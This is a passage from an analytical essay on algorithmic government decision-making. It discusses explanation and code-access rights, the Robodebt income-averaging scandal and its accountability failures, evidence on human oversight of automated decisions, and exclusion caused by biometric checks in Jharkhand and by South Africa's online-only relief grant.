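Administrative law in many countries already requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use a computer. Software makes this harder when nobody can reconstruct which rules and facts produced the result, a risk the Dutch government raises in Internetconsultatie.nl's *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*. In 2017 the country's highest administrative court ruled on nitrogen pollution permits that officials had granted with the help of a computer model. It held that the authorities had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the model in full, without waiting for a request, so that people could challenge them.

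Under the GDPR, people subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated them too risky. The credit company resisted giving a full explanation, citing trade secrets.

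The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it, nor would a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might help to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Such an explanation is easy to produce when the model simply adds up points. If *s* is the applicant's score, *c* the score needed and $w_j$ the points for each unit of factor *j*, then the change needed in that factor alone is

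$$\Delta x_j=\frac{c-s}{w_j}$$

Suppose an applicant scores 46 and needs 50. Every €100 of monthly income adds one point, and every year at the same address adds two. The company could tell her that she would have passed with €400 more a month or two more years at her address. She can check the income and address details it used, and perhaps point out that it has the wrong moving date. She can also work out that two years at an address count as much as €400 a month, so even a short explanation reveals something about the formula. In a neural network, the effect of one factor can depend on all the others, so an extra €400 a month may be enough for her but not for a neighbour with the same score.

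The court rejected a general rule that a company's trade secrets always outweigh the customer's right. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the person may see. The case concerned a private company, but public bodies must also follow the same article of the GDPR.

The main limit is the phrase "solely automated". The court had ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another organisation relies heavily on it. An agency can still argue that its software only advises the official who makes the decision, which is how Amsterdam describes Smart Check in its entry for the system. The person would then have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons, under which an official may explain the final decision without explaining why the model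 flagged her.

### BOSCO and the right to inspect code

Spain's Supreme Court ruled on the fourth kind of transparency, access to the code itself. Poorer and otherwise vulnerable households can get an electricity discount called the *bono social*. Electricity companies submit households' applications to BOSCO, government software that checks whether each household qualifies.

Civio, a Spanish organisation that does journalism and campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and test results but refused the code, mainly because of intellectual property. From those documents, Civio concluded that BOSCO was turning down some people who were entitled to the discount, including some on widows' pensions. The documents were enough to reveal these errors, but not to establish whether the running program contained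 others.

Two lower courts sided with the government, but on 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judges reasoned that a program which applies the law to decide people's entitlements affects their rights much as a written rule does, so the public has a strong interest in being able to check it. A public body's copyright did not automatically outweigh that interest. The court took the security objection seriously, but held that a general possibility of attack did not justify keeping the code secret, and that outside scrutiny could also help find and fix weaknesses.

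BOSCO was an unusually good case for disclosure. The government controlled the code, and the program followed fixed rules already public in legislation, so there was little legitimate reason to keep the code secret. A court might weigh the interests differently for a fraud model owned by a private supplier. Such a model's code would also reveal less, because the behaviour of a machine learning model depends mostly on the numbers it has learned from data. An outsider would need those numbers, and probably some test cases, to find out whom the model flags.

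### Objections to disclosure

Officials often worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. The Dutch government gave this as a reason for keeping SyRI's risk model secret, and there is good evidence that such gaming can happen. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied the poverty score that determines who can get social programmes in Colombia. After local officials received the formula in 1997, a suspiciously large number of households began to score just below the cut-off. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians were using the programmes to win votes.

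This supports keeping some details secret, particularly exact cut-offs and factors that are easy to fake. It is a weaker argument against publishing how often a model is wrong, since a cheat gains nothing from learning that 40% of flags are mistaken. Secrecy towards the public also has limits. In the Colombian case, insiders had the formula and seem to have done much of the cheating. Agencies can make gaming harder by using facts they can verify. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes a field experiment in Kenya that tested a related idea by paying people according to how an app classified their phone use. When people knew the rules, a model that took into account how hard each behaviour was to fake worked better than an ordinary one.

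Trade secrets raise a different problem, because a supplier may lose money if a competitor copies its method. If cities demanded full publication, some good suppliers might refuse to bid. But much of what the public needs isn't part of the method. The 21 FactSheets without performance results could have included an error rate and a description of the test without revealing how the product worked. For the method itself, the contract can allow the city's auditors to inspect the system in confidence, which resembles the solution in C-203/22. Inspection is less useful when the supplier has built on somebody else's model and can't see inside it either.

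Publishing code can help attackers find weaknesses, but it can also help defenders. In 2019 Swiss Post published the code of an online voting system before offering it for wider use. Computer security researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw that could have let an insider change votes without detection, and Swiss Post withdrew the system. Publication works best when the agency has the staff to fix what outsiders report and the code contains no passwords or personal records. An agency that can't promise quick repairs has a reasonable case for letting selected experts review the code first.

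The final objection is that hardly anyone can use the information. The Dutch auditors found that a third of entries were unintelligible to outsiders, and few benefit claimants will read source code. Entries should therefore be better written and tested on readers, but disclosure can work without every claimant reading them. Civio could read BOSCO's specification on behalf of people who had never heard of the program. The reasons for an individual decision, however, have to make sense on first reading, because the person who receives them may have only a few weeks to appeal and nobody to help her.

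### Does disclosure raise trust?

Experiments offer only limited support for governments' frequent claim that transparency earns trust. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested two of the four kinds of transparency. Participants read about an algorithm involved in either refusing a visa or flagging someone for suspected welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person got an explanation of the result. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and to some extent they also increased trust in the official who made the decision. The effects were not consistent across the two situations, so an agency can't assume that an explanation that increases trust in visa decisions will do the same for fraud checks.

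Giving people more information can also reduce their trust in a system. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec reported an experiment with 103 students on an online course, where an algorithm adjusted the marks that students gave each other. Students whose marks were lower than they had expected trusted the system less, unless they got an explanation of how it had adjusted the marks. The explanation no longer helped when he also showed them the raw marks and the calculation. The study was small, and course marks matter less to most people than decisions that affect their rent.

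Evidence on government openness in general is no more encouraging. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013), by Grimmelikhuijsen and three colleagues, reports experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea in which transparency had a weak and sometimes negative effect on trust.

Disclosure can be useful even when it lowers trust. An honest register entry for HMRC's travel match would have included how often its flags were wrong, and parents who read that should have trusted the match less. To test whether disclosure is useful, researchers would need to show people accurate descriptions of a reliable system and an unreliable one, and measure whether they could tell which was which.

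## Accountability: who answers when a system does harm

A public body can publish everything about a faulty system while nobody has to answer to the people the system harms. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) therefore defines accountability more narrowly than openness, as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints about public bodies). The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the explanation, and its judgement can have consequences ranging from bad publicity to prison. The forum need not impose consequences, but if it had no power to do so, the actor would only be volunteering information.

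Suppose an agency wrongly stops 500 people's benefits. If it publishes the error rate, it is transparent, but nobody in particular has to judge it. If it compensates the 500 people, it meets a legal liability, and it can often do so by settling without explaining anything. The manager who ignored the warnings may deserve moral blame even if no forum ever calls her to explain herself. Conversely, a minister may have to answer to parliament for a mistake that officials made before he took office.

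People also call officials "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that they are open and conscientious. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this virtue from the mechanism of answering to a forum. The distinction matters in practice because an agency staffed by conscientious people may still have nobody checking it.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid the benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and the law. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later investigated the scheme. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on a legal blog, reproduces the commission's overview.

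DHS compared the income people had declared each fortnight with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the software averaged the employer's total over the period the employer had given. Michigan's MiDAS also averaged employers' totals, but over 13 weeks, while the period DHS used was often a whole financial year. Averaging over a year leaves more room for error because income can change more in that time.

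For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 in total, then lose her job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, correctly declaring no earnings. Averaging divides the A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone who really earned A$1,000 would then be entitled to only A$50, so the software concludes that DHS overpaid the woman by A$450 a fortnight:

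$$13\times 0.5\times(1{,}000-100)=13\times 450=5{,}850$$

DHS also added a 10% penalty, bringing her bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates what she earned while she was working, but she claimed no benefit in those months, so that error does not reduce her bill. The method gives the right answer if income is steady, which is seldom the case for people who move in and out of work.

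Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, because the benefit is meant to help people when they have little or no money. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before Robodebt, but usually when the recipient agreed that their pay had been regular. DHS also had evidence that averaging alone was unreliable. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a DHS analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the figure staff had worked out by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but the finding should have prompted a closer look.

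### The burden of proof

DHS had matched its records against tax data for years, and had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen because they had the largest mismatches and seemed most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details.

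Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. DHS could do it faster only by leaving out most of the investigation, and the projected savings depended on this.

As a result, recipients had to do the investigating. DHS had previously needed to find evidence of a debt before raising one. Under Robodebt, if nobody could find any evidence, it averaged the person's income and raised a debt anyway. It asked people for details of work they had done as long as five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for six months and some employers had gone out of business. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters so that people would have to reply online.

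Many people never replied. DHS wrote to former recipients at addresses and through online accounts that they might have stopped using, and only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so DHS could have predicted that it would average most people's incomes. Others logged on and confirmed the correct total they saw for the year, but DHS did not warn them that it would use their answer to calculate a debt by averaging. By 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain how DHS had calculated the debts.

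The University of Sydney (2023) puts the final total at 794,000 debts, raised against about 526,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, gave an earlier estimate of about 433,000 people. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. Some of them had received too much in benefits, but DHS had no lawful proof of how much, and nobody knows how many of the debts would have been worth collecting. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that mothers told the royal commission about sons who had died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them.

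### The checks that did not stop it

DSS lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 a briefing for Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, noted that the law would have to change. He agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary legislation. But the version that went to the cabinet's budget committee in March said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The committee approved it. Cabinet was the first forum that could have stopped Robodebt, but the proposal gave it no reason to ask about averaging.

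The Administrative Appeals Tribunal heard appeals against benefit decisions. In March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. The Canberra Times reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with averaged debts in 431 cases. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114, but the royal commission found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law.

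DHS corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal but ignored the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this because first-tier hearings were private and the decisions were unpublished. An appeal to the second tier would have made the arguments public, but DHS did not appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted there was a significant tribunal ruling she had never read.

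DHS had little financial incentive to avoid losing at the tribunal. The government later cancelled or refunded A$1.751 billion of debts, an average of about A$2,200 each. At that average, giving up all 431 cases would have cost DHS less than A$1 million, while it had forecast savings of A$1.1 billion from the first three years' files. The tribunal could question and judge, as Bovens requires, but the consequences of losing were so small and so private that the department could treat them as a running cost.

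The Commonwealth Ombudsman began his own investigation in January 2017, after many newspaper reports of wrong debts. DSS gave him a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort, but not the 2014 opinion that questioned it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials sent it and said that DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the data. That was untrue, because the proposal had always included that step. In April the Ombudsman reported many practical problems but was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the available information and that the system's rules reflected the law.

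Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report whenever somebody questioned the scheme. Bovens notes that ombudsmen can be very effective even though many cannot impose sanctions. They rely instead on their reputation, and in this case officials who had misled the Ombudsman could use his to defend the scheme. The royal commission put some of the blame on the Ombudsman too, because it thought the explanation was unconvincing on its face and that he should have raised the question of legality in his report.

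Two women's Federal Court cases in 2019 finally made the government address whether the debts were lawful. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. Government lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court cases, who advised in September that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data. It then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income information could not establish a debt. Unlike the tribunal's decisions, the declaration was public, and its reasoning plainly applied to every averaged debt.

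### Inquiries, findings and payments

The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023, four years after the scheme ended. It established most of what is now known about who was told what. In a sealed chapter, it also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission.

The anti-corruption commission at first decided to do nothing. After complaints, the inspector who oversees it found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest concerning one of the six, and the commission agreed to have somebody else reconsider the decision. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes this history and the investigation that followed, in which more than 40 witnesses gave evidence.

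In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the result as clearing him of misleading cabinet. The royal commission had also thought that Withnell set out to mislead cabinet, but the anti-corruption commission accepted that others might have persuaded him by then that no new law was needed.

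Neither Withnell nor Wilson will be prosecuted based on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that both made important admissions during its investigation, but the law does not allow prosecutors to use that evidence against them. The remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Two parts of Bovens's definition conflict here. People explain themselves more fully when their answers can't be used to convict them, so a forum that wants a full account may have to give up the heaviest consequences.

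Compensation came sooner, but still slowly. The government settled a class action in November 2020 in an agreement worth A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a Federal Court judge approved a further A$548.5 million on 23 June 2026. This includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The earlier agreement had not taken account of what the royal commission uncovered, so making officials explain themselves probably helped the claimants get more.

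SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That appears to be the A$1.751 billion of refunded and cancelled debts plus the two settlements, which total A$2.41 billion. Most of it is therefore money the government had no lawful basis to demand, not money it spent. Eureka Street gives the figure that accompanied the royal commission's report, a cost of A$565.2 million from a scheme meant to raise A$1.7 billion. Adding the 2026 settlement brings that cost to about A$1.1 billion, which is probably a better guide to what taxpayers lost.

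Taxpayers also fund the compensation, so the people who designed Robodebt pay no more of it than anyone else. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an agency's conduct that outsiders can't tell who is responsible. One way to deal with this is to hold the organisation accountable as a whole. A forum can instead hold the person at the top responsible for everyone, as happened when the Dutch cabinet resigned over childcare benefits, or make each official answer for their own part. Bovens considers this last approach the fairest. In Australia, individual accountability took 11 years from the cabinet committee's decision, and two of the DHS officials who developed the idea seem to have believed that averaging was lawful.

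The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several aimed at the forums that had failed. It recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions, that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and that a body have the power to audit automated decisions. The anti-corruption commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Progress on automation seems slower. Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was still calling in March 2026 for a law to govern how the public service uses automated decisions.

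### Does human oversight keep someone accountable?

Robodebt sent out debts that no official had checked, so it is natural to conclude that somebody should have checked them. Human oversight is an arrangement in which an official reviews or can overturn a system's output, and governments often present it as a guarantee that a person remains responsible. The argument needs four premises:

1. An official really does review the output before it harms anyone.
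2. The official can tell a right output from a wrong one.
3. The official's corrections improve the decisions overall.
4. The official is the right person to answer for the result.

Ben Green (2021), a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts all four in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

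A public body may be able to avoid a rule against solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve", and the GDPR's right to an explanation has the same gap. European regulators have said that a token gesture does not count, but Green found that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight precisely. Many laws also give people a right to human review only after the decision, and only if they ask for it. This leaves the person harmed to challenge the decision, much as Robodebt did.

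Review also costs money. In late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. If an officer spent five minutes on each, DHS would need about 44 full-time staff, but five minutes is hardly enough to read the file. At two hours each, it would need more than 1,000. An agency that adopted a system to save on staff has a strong reason to choose the five-minute review.

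People can fail to spot a system's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer and look less hard at other evidence. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Training reduces this bias but does not remove it. In some experiments, explaining the system's output made people trust wrong recommendations more.

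Other results are more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores calls about possible child neglect, Green cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the model's mistakes. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, that tested whether people followed a prediction despite warning signs from other sources. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. This is some evidence against a particular bias toward computers, but it doesn't show that officials catch errors, because people can defer too much to experts as well.

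**Improving the decisions.** An official who overrides a system often isn't enough, because she may override it in the wrong cases. Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *h* the share of wrong outputs that she overturns, and *m* the share of right outputs that she overturns by mistake. If each decision is a plain yes or no, the share of decisions that are right after her review is

$$a(1-m)+(1-a)h$$

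which is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{h}{m}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If a system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if she is more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. If she catches half of the errors but overturns a tenth of the correct outputs, accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. The same reviewer would improve a much less accurate system, such as HMRC's travel match, which was right in 54% of its trial investigations. She would raise that to about 72%.

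Green makes a similar argument against oversight, that an agency should improve a system or stop using it if officials must constantly override it to make it acceptable. But oversight may be worthwhile even if it makes decisions less accurate overall. If 900 of 1,000 fraud flags are right, this reviewer would spare 50 innocent people and let 90 overpayments go. Many people would accept that exchange if the alternative was to stop 50 innocent families' income.

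There is evidence of harmful overrides in American courts, where judges see a tool's score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend or fail to appear. Green reports that judges in several places often detained people whom the tool had recommended for release, and were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A judge who departs from a score may know something the tool does not, but the racial difference is harder to explain innocently.

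Green's most important objection is that the official who reviews a case is the easiest person to blame when something goes wrong, although she did not choose the system, its cut-off or her daily caseload. This would be true even if reviewers were good at their job. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the technology, and by Green's account the chief himself had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

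In Bovens's terms, this makes the wrong actor answer to the forum. The detective can explain why he trusted one match, but not why the city bought the system or how the city tested it, and those decisions affect the next suspect.

### The defence of oversight

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), argue that correcting errors is only one of several jobs a person may do in an automated process. A person can also slow it down, give reasons, take over in an emergency, or treat someone with respect. A reviewer who does not improve accuracy may therefore still be useful. They agree with Green, however, that lawmakers often require a human without deciding what that person should do, and that some people are there mainly to take the blame.

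*Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (Reuben Binns, 2020) gives a reason for human judgment that doesn't depend on prediction. A model treats two people alike if their recorded data are alike, but justice sometimes requires an official to consider what sets them apart. For instance, one claimant may have missed a deadline because her father was dying. The database has no field for that, and its designers could not have listed every such reason beforehand.

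This is a good argument for officials who have discretion and time to listen, but a much weaker one for officials who glance at a score and confirm it, as many oversight rules permit. It also concerns justice in the individual case, so it doesn't settle who should answer for a system that is wrong in thousands of cases. Green doesn't want to abolish human review, but he wants agencies to justify the system and show that the proposed oversight works before they use it. They would do this in a document open to public approval, similar to an impact assessment.

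### What makes review real

Reviewers need information that the software did not have. An officer who sees only the averaged income can do little except confirm it, but one who can call the employer may quickly learn that the job ended in December. DHS officers had the power to contact employers before Robodebt, and this did more to prevent false debts than simply having a person review each case would have.

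Experiments have also found that people use an algorithm's advice better if they must make a provisional decision before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that this and similar techniques reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though people liked them less. The participants were not officials with a backlog, so an agency should expect some staff to enter an arbitrary answer just to reach the next screen.

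Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override a score. This discourages careless overrides, but tired staff will accept the score if overriding it takes more work. An agency can require reasons for both accepting and overriding scores, or for any decision that would hurt someone. To measure how well review works, it can mix in old cases whose right answer is known and count how often reviewers overturn wrong outputs (*h* in the formula above) and right ones (*m*). Without these counts, the agency doesn't know whether its reviewers help.

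Corrections have to reach somebody who can change the system. A senior official should sign the decision to use it and have to explain its error rate to an outside forum that can see the underlying records. The tribunal members in Australia were independent, legally trained and mostly right, but each of their decisions corrected only one debt. If DHS had been required to appeal or stop averaging after, say, ten reversals on the same ground, it would have had to defend the method in public years before the Amato case.

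## Inclusivity: who is shut out

Inclusivity, as a standard for digital government, means that everyone entitled to a service can obtain it. Someone who never manages to apply for a benefit has no decision to appeal, and the agency may not know she exists, whereas the people Robodebt wrongly charged at least had a debt notice to take to a tribunal.

This is different from treating everyone inside the system equally. Suppose a benefits office approves 80% of entitled applicants and succeeds in paying 90% of those it approves, in towns and villages alike. But 90% of entitled townspeople apply, compared with 45% of entitled villagers, who have worse phone coverage. The shares of entitled people who get their money are then

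$$0.90\times0.80\times0.90\approx 65\%\qquad 0.45\times0.80\times0.90\approx 32\%$$

An auditor who compared the office's decisions would find no difference between town and village applicants, because the villagers who didn't apply are not in the files.

An exclusion error occurs when a person entitled to a service is refused it or cut off from it. Entitled people who never apply also go without, though no one has refused them. The reason is often administrative burden, meaning the learning, paperwork and stress involved in claiming. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, whose *Administrative Burden* (2018) made the term widely known, argue that governments sometimes use such burdens to make policy without announcing it. Software can remove one burden, such as a day spent queuing, and add another, such as needing a smartphone with mobile data.

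### When a falling caseload looks like success

A fall in claims may mean that fewer people need help, that fraudulent claimants have given up, or that people entitled to help have given up. All three save money, so a budget report can't show which one caused the fall.

Recipients of SNAP, the main US food-aid programme, must periodically prove that they still qualify. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) compared recipients whose renewal interviews were early in the month with those whose interviews were late. Those with late dates had less time to rebook a missed interview and were over 20% less likely to renew. Interview dates were unrelated to income, so the extra people who dropped out were no less entitled than the rest. They lost an average of $600 over the next year. Many soon re-enrolled, but a quarter stayed out for more than a year.

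On a larger scale, Indiana had IBM process welfare applications remotely for two thirds of its counties, which replaced much of the help that local caseworkers had given. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared these counties with the rest of the state. After one year, enrolment was down 15% in food aid, 24% in cash assistance and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Much of the Medicaid loss persisted after the state dropped the system.

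Some economists defend administrative burdens because they expect people who don't really need a benefit not to bother with the forms. Wu and Meyer found some support for this among new applicants, where the less needy were more likely to drop out. Among existing recipients, however, the needier were more likely to drop out, a difference that an average over both groups would hide. Matt Unrath studied the quarterly reports that SNAP recipients had to file and concluded that abolishing them improved welfare. Even if frequent checks mostly deter people who earn more, running them costs more than the better targeting saves.

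### Fingerprint checks on food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. Dealers can steal from it by giving customers less than their full ration or by recording sales that never took place. To stop the false records, the state of Jharkhand began requiring a fingerprint check at the shop. The dealer's machine compared the customer's fingerprint with the one on record for their Aadhaar number, a 12-digit identity number that India issues to residents.

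The state let researchers randomise the order in which areas got the machines. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports the results of the trial, which covered 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries. The checks began in 2016 in 87 randomly chosen sub-districts, while the other 45 continued without them until May 2017. The researchers surveyed households in early 2017, when only the first group had the checks.

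On their own, the checks did not reduce leakage, the gap between the grain the state sends to dealers and the grain households receive. They slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting its ration. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less.

There was little identity fraud for the fingerprint checks to prevent. Jean Drèze and colleagues point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that at most 3% of ration cards in the trial area were fake, although leakage was still about 20%. A fingerprint shows that a customer came to the shop, but not whether the dealer gave her the full 20 kilograms or only 15.

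The fingerprint checks caused trouble for widows, the elderly and manual workers, whose fingerprints may be worn. An average failure rate can hide how serious this is. Suppose 5% of fingerprint readings fail. If the failures are random, only one customer in 8,000 is left without food after three attempts. If they all come from the 5% of customers whose fingers the machine can never read, one in 20 is left without food, and it is the same people every month.

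In July 2017 the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer, a reform called reconciliation. If the records showed that a customer had not collected her 20 kilograms, the dealer would get 20 kilograms less the next month. This gave dealers less to steal, but it also gave them a reason to turn away customers whose fingerprints failed, because the state would no longer replace grain handed out without a record.

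The state applied the rule to past months as well. By the end of June, the average dealer in the areas that got the machines first supposedly had 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, about a month's supply. The state told dealers to hand that out before it sent more, but many no longer had it. In those areas, an extra 1.6 million people, or 13% of beneficiaries, got nothing in the first month. Over the four months the policy lasted, households bore 49% of the cut in grain through smaller rations. The state then suspended the policy until August 2018.

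Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. They mostly blame how the state managed the transition. Areas that got the machines later had smaller stocks on paper and suffered less disruption, so they infer that starting those paper stocks at zero might have cut theft without hurting households.

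Drèze and colleagues call the episode "pain without gain". They object that reconciliation began everywhere at once, so the evidence that leakage fell comes from a comparison over time and not from the randomised trial. The fall had also mostly faded within three months. In their view, the state briefly recovered grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and the inference about a fresh start is speculative. They seem right about what the experiment can support. Both teams accept its main result, that the fingerprint requirement alone excluded people and did not reduce theft.

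Theft also excludes people, and identity checks can reduce it. A widow goes hungry if her dealer sells her rice, just as she does if her fingerprint fails. In Jharkhand, leakage had been 80–85% in the early 2000s. Evidence for identity checks comes from an earlier randomised trial in the state of Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar found that biometric smartcards reduced leakage from both a public employment scheme and pensions, and that beneficiaries overwhelmingly preferred the new system. Andhra Pradesh brought payments closer to people's homes and continued to pay those without a card in the old way. An identity check can therefore be worth having if it makes collection easier and has a fallback.

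### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to relieve hunger among unemployed adults during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to people aged 18 to 59 whose income is 624 rand or less. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) puts the payment at about 23 US dollars, just over half the food poverty line.

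Since April 2022 people have had to apply for the grant online, although claimants of South Africa's other means-tested grants can go to an office. The South African Social Security Agency checks each applicant against government databases, including those on tax, unemployment insurance and student aid. It also asks the applicant's bank how much money came in that month, and relies on the bank's answer if the two checks conflict. The agency repeats the checks every month.

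Judge Leonard Twala (2025) recounts in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* that between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The approval rate was 69% in both months, so an official who watched only that rate would not have noticed that 5.3 million fewer people were approved.

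The new online rule can't explain all of this. The same regulations cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350, so some people no longer qualified, and others may have applied later. After a legal challenge, the government raised the limit to 624 rand. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and 8.3 million (59%) were approved. The Treasury then cut the grant's budget from 44 billion rand to 36 billion. As in the US examples, the low number of approvals looked like low need.

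The government has estimated that 18.3 million people have incomes below the limit, more than twice the number receiving the grant. That gap includes people who never applied, so it is not a count of wrongful refusals. Lawyers for the two groups that brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, cited an estimate that the checks falsely reject 35% of entitled claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. The estimate is based on the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not on re-examining a sample of refusals, which would be much better evidence.

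Even with up-to-date records, the bank check can count the same money as income more than once. If a woman receives 700 rand and passes it to her sister, who passes it to their mother, the check can count 700 rand as income for each of them. All three would then be over the limit for that month, although the family received only 700 rand in total. The two groups gave this double-counting as one of their objections.

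Twala ruled for them on 23 January 2025. He accepted that a state paying out public money needs safeguards, and he allowed the application form to ask how people support themselves. But he found no reasonable justification for the online-only rule. The government had suggested people could borrow a smartphone from a relative or their chief, but he considered this irrelevant, partly because remote areas may have no network. He also held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments. Financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it, so an uncle's one-off gift doesn't count.

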